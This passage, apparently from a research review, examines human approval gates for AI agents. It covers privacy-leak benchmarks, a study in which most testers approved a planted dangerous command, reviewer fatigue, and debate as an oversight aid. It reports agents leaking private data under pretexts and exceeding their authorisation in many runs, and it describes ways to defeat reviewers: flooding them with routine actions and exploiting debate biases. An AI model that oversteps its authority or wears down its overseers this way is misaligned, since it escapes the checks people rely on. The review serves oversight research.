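| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4 | 56.0% | 61.4% |

Most of these leaks were partial. When GPT-5 knew which facts were private, it fully disclosed 5.0% of them and hinted at another 20.0%. A gate on the prescription file would not prevent such leaks, because the health-records agent could still mention during a helpful conversation that the traveller's cardiologist has advised against long flights.

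A language model scored the leaks, so the exact percentages are uncertain. *PiSAs* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents that serve several users, also criticises *MAGPIE* for deciding ad hoc which facts are private instead of applying contextual integrity.

Agents did worse when another agent gave a plausible reason for wanting the data. In *ConVerse*, attempts to extract private data during travel planning succeeded between 28% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5 leaked the most, although it had leaked the least in *MAGPIE*. Results also varied by task. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up healthcare data in 96% of attempts when the task was buying insurance, but in 50% when it was buying a house. The reason probably sounds more convincing where health is relevant, as it is to an insurer. The assistants could not check the other agent's claims, and the researchers leave the effect of approval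 gates to future work.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently. The problem remained in the spring of 2026, when *AgentSocialBench* (2026) tested eight models in more than 300 scenarios and concluded that better prompts alone would not make such exchanges safe. A request can also be excessive without being malicious. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) examined what agents collect while they work, as well as what they reveal, and found that all the agents it tested often acquired sensitive information their tasks did not require.

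If the holding agent decides when to consult the owner, its mistakes limit what the owner can catch. Suppose it passes on half of all improper requests and grants the rest itself. An owner who refuses 62% of the improper requests that arrive, as Wu and colleagues' participants did when they recognised unneeded data, would stop only 31% of the total. A fixed rule that sends every request for medical records to the owner would avoid this loss, but the owner would have many more prompts to answer.

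## What repetition and rare bad requests do to the approver

Most of the experiments so far asked people to make only a few judgements, and bad cases were common. An employee who handles outside requests for a clinic's records might see hundreds in a week, nearly all of them proper, and have other work to do. Even someone who could judge any one of those requests well may read the two-hundredth less carefully than the first.

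### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest test of this involves coding agents, which ask permission before running commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers working in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

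Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier that checks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers blocked. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
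| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 5% of the commands that got past the reviewer and 15% of those the reviewer blocked. Adding a tester behind the reviewer would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to only 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been overrepresented among those who reached 50. Fatigue also can't fully explain the missed commands, since testers early in a session already missed about five in six.

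The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a traveller guarding personal prescriptions would presumably read more carefully. In Anthropic's data from real projects, 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions flagged by its safety systems contained a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions that used the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm.

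Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures when it announced that the automated reviewer would become the default. It had designed the reviewer to block destructive and irreversible actions, so the test favoured the reviewer. The software developer Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts wear people out and prefers the automated reviewer. He notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

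The experiment also gives no false refusal rate for either side. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, found that the reviewer blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but this figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct.

Finally, these were commands, not requests for data. A professional tester can recognise a clearly dangerous command by reading it, so the 13.6% probably mostly measures whether people read the commands. But the traveller could read every word of the insurer's request and still be unable to check it.

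### What users do with prompts on their own projects

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, each of which interrupts them over a single step. As the example of approvers A and B showed, an approval rate can't distinguish a careful approver from a careless one, and most commands are harmless. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task before starting, which is something users care about, they reject it 39% of the time. They may simply dislike the approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch danger. It still shows that they don't approve everything the agent proposes.

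Some users get rid of prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

People who are careful about one kind of checking may be careless about another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents more.

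Developers told Salerno and colleagues that they had grown less careful, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. The researchers conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than growing trust.

Even an attentive approver can miss a bad request if the prompt leaves out what they need to know. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt lacked necessary information (a few reports involved both). For example, a harmless-looking command that builds a program may run a script that reads the user's login key, without the prompt showing this. People post the failures that upset them, so these proportions may not hold for failures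 in general.

### Why people miss what they seldom see

People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 baggage-screening experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how many bags contained a target. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did.

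People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An approver who often sees excessive requests might still miss an unusual kind, such as a request for a relative's records.

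In signal detection theory, a person can miss a target because of low sensitivity or a high criterion. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before reporting one. At a gate, the criterion is how suspicious a request must look before the approver refuses it.

Suppose proper requests have suspiciousness levels that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and bad requests have levels that follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An approver who refuses everything above 1 catches 84% of bad requests and wrongly refuses 16% of proper ones. If the approver raises the threshold to 2, these rates fall to 50% and 2%, although the approver is just as able to tell the two kinds apart.

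Raising the threshold can be sensible. In 1,000 requests with 10 bad ones, the lower threshold would catch between three and four more bad requests but wrongly refuse about 135 more good ones. The lower threshold is worth it only if a wrongful release does more than about 40 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A leaked medical history might well do that much harm, but an approver who adjusts the threshold by habit hasn't made the calculation.

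The evidence suggests that rare targets mainly raise people's criterion, which is how sure they must be before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. The smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

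The effect was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and such feedback keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. Some experiments without this feedback found no prevalence effect, and in a few tasks people did the opposite and began to count borderline cases as members of the rare category. Approvers rarely learn whether they were right, so they might be less affected than people in the laboratory. But an approver who says yes hundreds of times without hearing of any harm may take that as confirmation that the approvals were right.

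In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback protected people from advisers who were often wrong. It may help less when nearly every request is proper, because approvers would mostly learn from immediate feedback that they were right to approve.

Most of these studies involve looking for an object, but the effect also appears when people classify cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one condition, 10% of cases were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. Combining judgements from more people did not reduce the misses.

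Suppose three approvers judge independently and each catches 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did. If a majority decides, the three catch only about 5%. If any one of them can block a request, they catch about 35%. But if each refuses 3% of proper requests, the three would refuse almost 9% under that rule.

### Attention over time

People also detect fewer signals the longer they watch for them, which is called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the research to Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial and reported its occasional double steps. Their performance reliably declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive did not.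 A written reminder to read carefully may not help approvers either.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. People might become worse at telling signals from noise, demand more evidence before they respond, or briefly stop paying attention. One group reanalysed a large study that had seemed to show the first of these and found evidence of lapses in attention instead. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and reached a similar conclusion about rare targets in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

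Mackworth's test is an imperfect comparison for an approval gate, because someone who looked away during the test missed the signal for good, whereas an approval prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. But an approver whose mind has wandered can still press the button without reading the request.

People overseeing AI agents can quickly lose their suspicion after seeing an agent fail. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants sometimes saw an agent fail visibly and later received work with a hidden defect. They found and fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases when the defective work came immediately after the failure, but in 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, but they give reason to doubt that an approver who catches one improper request will stay alert for the rest of the day.

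### The same approver at different base rates

A low catch rate does more damage when there are more bad requests to catch. Suppose an approver handles 1,000 requests, of which 10 deserve refusal, and catches 13.6% of the bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did. On average, the approver would stop 1.4 bad requests and let 8.6 through. If the approver also refused 3% of the 990 proper requests, or about 30, only about 4% of all refusals would be of bad requests. The false refusal rate is unlikely to be much higher than 3%, because users in Anthropic's usage data rejected only 3% of all prompts.

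The approver would also learn the wrong lesson from these refusals, because 30 of the 31 people or agents turned away had a proper request and a reason to complain, while the owners of the wrongly released records might never find out. Even a reviewer that caught 89% of bad requests would be wrong in about three quarters of its refusals if it also refused 3% of proper ones.

There is no good estimate of how often real agents request data they should not have. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem, how often agents do something their user has not authorised. Four models were tested in 24 configurations on 286 tasks, developed from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations, and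 giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall.

The table shows what the same approver would achieve if 19.2% of requests were bad.

| Per 1,000 requests | 1% are bad | 19.2% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 1.4 | 26.1 |
| Bad requests approved | 8.6 | 165.9 |
| Proper requests refused | 29.7 | 24.2 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 4% | 52% |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 0.9% | 17.5% |

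When bad requests are more common, the approver's refusals are much more likely to be right and the approvals much less likely. The prevalence effect might keep approvals from becoming quite so unreliable, since people who see bad requests more often tend to catch a larger share of them.

The 19.2% is a rate per run, and the share of bad requests in an ordinary queue would probably be smaller. If each run produced twenty requests and at most one was bad, about 1% of requests would be bad, as in the first column. The two columns could then describe the same agents, with the rate given per request in the first and per run in the second. Zhang and colleagues also chose tasks on which agents were known to overstep, which raises the rate.

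Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. This is only a correlation, and the simulated user refused every unauthorised action an agent proposed. A person who approves 97% of prompts would probably prevent less. Agents also overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than in response to planted malicious instructions (17.6%). An approver who looks only for signs of an attack would miss much of this overreach.

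Rarity alone doesn't explain why people approve too much. In Yan's comparison of permission designs, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the people who explicitly approved most of the overreach were supervising an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's goals. Every action that accessed private data was among those 7, so it would have been correct to refuse all access to private data.

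### When more prompts make a gate weaker

If fatigue lowers the catch rate, sending an approver more requests could let more bad ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this in a simulation. An automated guard scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer spots a dangerous action with probability

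*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *n* is the number of actions reviewed so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. The probability of catching a dangerous action then falls by 2 percentage points per review, to 50% at the fiftieth and 20% from the sixty-fifth onwards.

With that capacity, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent 64% of all actions. At a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%. If the share is lower than the best one, the guard lets too many dangerous actions run, and if it is higher, the reviewer tires too early.

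This is a model, not a study of people. Turan says the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, and that nobody has yet fitted the curve to real reviewers. The 125 actions were deliberately difficult, and one person decided which were dangerous.

The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers, whose figures allow a rougher calculation. Suppose 100 requests arrive in a day, and an approver catches 17% of the bad ones among the first fifty and 5% among the rest. If bad requests are spread evenly, the approver catches 11% of them. If a filter sends the approver only the 20 most suspicious requests and lets the rest through, the approver catches 17% of the bad requests among those 20 and none of the others. The filter therefore helps only if it sends the approver at least 65% of the bad requests (0.11 ÷ 0.17). Even a perfect filter would raise the catch rate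 only to 17%, so reducing the workload can't make up for an approver who doesn't read or can't judge the requests.

A dishonest requester can also exploit the approver's fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among routine ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 routine actions was enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the guard sent 26%, the attack did not work until the attacker had added about 100 routine actions, and it took about 250 to succeed as often as under the stricter guard. An insurer's agent could try something similar by requesting each month of the five-year prescription record separately. Limiting the number of requests from one company would make this harder.

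### Planting bad requests on purpose

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the damage can outlast a working day. The more an agent does, the less the approver practises the underlying work, and the harder it becomes to notice the agent's mistakes. If companies train agents on approvals, a tired approver who accepts any fluent explanation would also teach agents to write such explanations.

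Mitchell and colleagues present an argument, and much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from people's own accounts. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as they happen. Lost expertise is mainly a danger for professional approvers, since the traveller had no actuarial skill to lose.

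One proposal is to plant known errors, called canaries, to measure how many the approver catches. A run of misses could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. At a data gate, the canary would be a request that clearly deserves refusal, and the software would release nothing if the approver accepted it. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind, with one planted command per session.

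Measuring one approver's catch rate with planted requests takes many tests. If an approver catches 3 of 20, the measured rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%. An organisation could get a more precise figure by pooling results across its staff, but that figure would describe the approval process as a whole, not any one approver. Measuring the false refusal rate would also require test requests known to be proper.

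Many countries already require airports to test baggage screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons and explosives into the X-rays of real bags (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall too low must take further training.

Planted targets can also improve performance. Becker and colleagues asked students to find a letter T among similar shapes when only 10% of displays contained one. Adding displays that always contained a T, and giving feedback after each, helped the students find more of the real targets without noticeably increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with two target letters, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The planted targets seemed to help by making targets appear more common, not through the feedback alone.

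Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies in an earlier study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people read each scan.

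Testing approvers is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the scores to judge performance. Staff might then focus on spotting the tests. A traveller who receives a few requests a year would probably find fake ones annoying and might begin to doubt the real ones.

The tests also have to resemble the bad requests that matter. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two target letters, people became no better at finding the other. If the same holds for data requests, a clinic that plants requests for the wrong patient's records may make its staff better at spotting those but no better at noticing when an insurer asks for five years of prescriptions and needs only one.

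## Adding a second AI that argues against the request

Breaks, planted requests and lighter workloads may keep an approver alert, but they don't teach the approver statistics. Debate is meant to make up for that missing knowledge. Two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, so the judge hears objections a layperson might never think of.

### How a debate at a gate would work

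In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. At the end, a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

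In their example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that the agents chose to contest, not every argument about the two places.

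The insurer's agent would argue for releasing the prescriptions, and an agent working for the traveller would argue against it. The insurer's agent might say that a one-year record would miss 40% of the risky customers. The opposing agent might reply that these customers may simply be older, and that the insurer already knows the traveller's age. The insurer's agent could answer that the difference remains within each age group. The opposing agent might then ask for those figures, or suggest sharing only a yes or no answer on whether the medication has changed twice. The traveller would then read the exchange and decide. Nobody appears to have tested such a debate on real data requests.

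### Why a lie might be easier to refute than to defend

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent does best by being honest, because its opponent can expose any lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting, but they describe mathematical games in which it does.

One such game is about counting prime numbers. Suppose an agent says there are 170 below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all, but can add and can check whether a single number is prime. The opponent asks how many of the primes are below 500 and how many are above. The true figures are 95 and 73, so any two figures that add up to 170 must include a wrong one. The opponent picks the half with the wrong figure and asks the agent to split that count in the same way. After about ten rounds, the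 dispute has shrunk to one number, which the judge can check.

The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. Take a judge that can do only polynomial-time computations, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If one agent supplies an answer to check, the judge can settle those in NP. In a debate, the first agent wins if it has a statement *x*₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies (*x*₁), it has a further statement *x*₂, and so on, that leads the judge *H* to accept:

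∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

Here *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". With perfect play and polynomially many turns, such a debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists think this class is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy, since real agents don't play perfectly and real judges aren't algorithms.

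They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image and named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were random. Then an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its claim during the game. A gate could similarly make the requesting agent commit to its purpose and reasons before it sees any objection.

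Neither program could lie about the pixels. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. The insurer's claims records are hidden from the traveller's agent, so it can't tell whether heart patients really made 2.3 times as many emergency claims. It can only say that the insurer has shown no proof, which would often be true of an honest insurer too.

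The judge must also be willing to accept a sound refutation, and Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever they want to believe. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a compelling lie can defeat the right answer on some questions, such as which of two immigration policies is better for society. The agents must be real opponents too, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists this assumption as a limitation of simple debate. If the insurer supplied both agents, the traveller would have little reason to trust the objections.

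### What happened when people judged debates

The most relevant experiment is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which collected 507 judgements from people across five conditions. It covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants in each condition started with a false general belief about their topic.

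Each participant chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence. Those in the debate condition then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended one of the statements and answered the participant's questions. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

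| Condition | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | no |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | no |

Debate helped people and a single adviser (consultancy) did not, but debate's 16-point gain is less impressive than it sounds. The debate group started below 50%, so its score would have risen somewhat even if the debate had only made people unsure and they had guessed. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and a group that size could score 57.6% by luck. The nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

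In the third condition, the researchers asked about a different subtopic after the debate, to test whether people had corrected their general belief. The score was slightly higher than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. A traveller who has read a good debate about prescriptions may therefore be no better prepared for the next insurer's request for hospital letters.

An accuracy of 57.6% would be far too low for approving data requests. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests should be refused, and approvers judge proper and improper requests with that same accuracy. They would refuse 17 of the 30 improper requests, but also 411 of the 970 proper ones. Real approvers know that most requests are proper, so they would approve more of the proper ones, but they would also miss more of the improper ones.

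People were right more often when they were confident. The researchers pooled the debate judgements with those of people who went on to discuss a debate in a group. Overall, 61.3% of these judgements were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. A gate could record how sure approvers are and send doubtful cases to an expert.

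AI judges had less to gain from a debate. With no prompting about what to believe, GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time before a debate and 90.4% after it. Under the same conditions, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. None of the three small open models improved significantly, and one, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. But the larger models were far more accurate before a debate than people were after one, so someone who wanted the right answer on these topics would have done better to ask one of those models.

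### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people with firmer views. Half of its 68 participants held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. In 448 debates and 448 consultancies, they judged whether factual claims were true, and they could question the AI in both formats. The AI, GPT-4o, had scientific sources to cite.

| Participants | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
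|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Among people with mainstream beliefs, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Debate mainly helped people who were already right keep their answer. Those with mainstream beliefs abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

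Debate also made people's confidence more accurate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability someone gives an event and what happens (1 if it occurs, 0 if not), so lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after hearing from a single adviser they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

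These results suggest that an opposing agent would help a traveller hold on to sound doubts they already have about a request. The results give less reason to expect that it would correct a traveller who starts out wrong.

### Style and speaking order

Adding an opposing AI doesn't neutralise persuasive writing. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Participants had not read the stories, and the researchers told the debaters not to invent facts.

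In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include logical fallacies or return to facts the side had introduced early. Across these techniques, rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong. Estimates for each technique ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used such a technique. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might be less misleading.

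Speaking order had a larger effect. People named the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. These figures average 52%, little better than guessing, although the researchers had made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers suspected most. At a gate, the requesting agent would normally speak first. Showing the objection first, or varying the order, would at least stop the requester from always having that advantage.

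Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that debate works better when the judge has something concrete to check.

### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Earlier debate experiments support the same conclusion. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate about long reading passages did not help people answer questions. But in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't otherwise see, judges were more accurate with two opposing debaters than with a single consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that many of the mistakes with a single consultant happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

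*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) repeated the success with AI debaters. People who had not seen the text answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Judges also became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training models to win debates also made AI judges more accurate, but training single consultants to persuade did not.

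Then *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the AI judge answer alone. Much of the earlier gain apparently came from finding evidence. A judge needs no expertise to accept that a verified quotation is in the text, and an opponent can quote the passage that the other side left out.

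This suggests that an opposing agent would be most useful when the traveller can check its argument. If the insurer's published rules ask for one year of prescriptions, the agent can find that line and show it to the traveller. But if the dispute is about whether the insurer corrected properly for age, the traveller hears the two agents disagree on a technical question and has nothing to look up.

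### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that would predict when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was right. The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models.

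In three of the five pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right solutions about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge at this. The judges also checked less when there was a critic. Without one, one judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. When it could read a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and summarised the disagreement instead.

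The condition makes sense for a gate, although five pairs of AI models can't establish a rule about people, and the problems had answers that a program could test. An opposing agent would almost certainly know more statistics than the traveller, so it should meet the first half of the condition if it has the relevant facts. The traveller may be unable to meet the second half. They could confirm in a minute that "the insurer's application form asks for one year", but they couldn't check a good objection like "the comparison ignores age".

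It also matters that the critic can agree with a request. Irving and colleagues wanted agents to choose their own answers, so that two honest agents could defend the same one. If the critic had to object to every request, the traveller could learn from what an objection said, but not from the fact that the critic had objected. If the critic usually said "this looks normal", an objection would be a real warning.

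Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who read the whole debate. This could decide whether a busy approver has time to use the method. A debate with three turns of 100 words per side takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so an employee with 300 requests a week would spend more than twelve hours reading. One justification and one objection of the same length take less than a minute.

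### When checking makes things worse

Checking facts doesn't always help a judge. In a small experiment, two AIs debated questions about invented worlds, with one arguing for a wrong answer. Both had a full description of each world. The AI judge couldn't see the descriptions but could use another model to check whether particular statements were true.

| Questions the judge could ask | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
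|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge: wrong side won | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Weaker judge: wrong side won | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

In a smaller test that allowed 20 questions, the stronger judge made no mistakes. When judges had only a few questions, they often put too much weight on what they had happened to check. Sometimes the checking model rejected the honest debater's statement over a detail, even though the statement was right in substance. In other cases the judge confirmed that the dishonest debater's statement was true but overlooked that it was irrelevant.

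A traveller could easily make the second mistake, for instance by confirming that heart disease is a common reason for medical emergencies abroad and then trusting everything else the insurer's agent said. A fact is worth checking only if the two sides would expect different results. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AIs cooperate, rather than compete to persuade, by reducing their disagreement to simple points of this kind that a weak judge can verify. The insurer's agent and the traveller's agent might agree, for example, that the dispute depends on whether the insurer's rules require five years of records from everyone.

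### Asking several people

Panels gave the best human results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. When the researchers combined several people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident people, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers calculated these figures afterwards from judgements they had already collected, and no panel voted together.

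Simple probability explains much of the gain. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.576, this is about 61%. But if each person is right 42% of the time, the majority is right only 38% of the time. Voting magnifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong, so a panel is useful only after something else, such as a debate, has made its members better than chance.

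Discussing the debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Among AI judges, discussion often led to conformity. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. A clinic that wanted several employees to approve sensitive requests should therefore collect their votes before they discuss the request, and it would have to pay for each of them to read the debate. A panel is not an option for the traveller, who has to decide alone on a phone.

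### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can fail even with an attentive judge and a capable opponent if the argument is obfuscated, meaning that nobody can find its flaw without a lot of work. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say where the reasoning fails.

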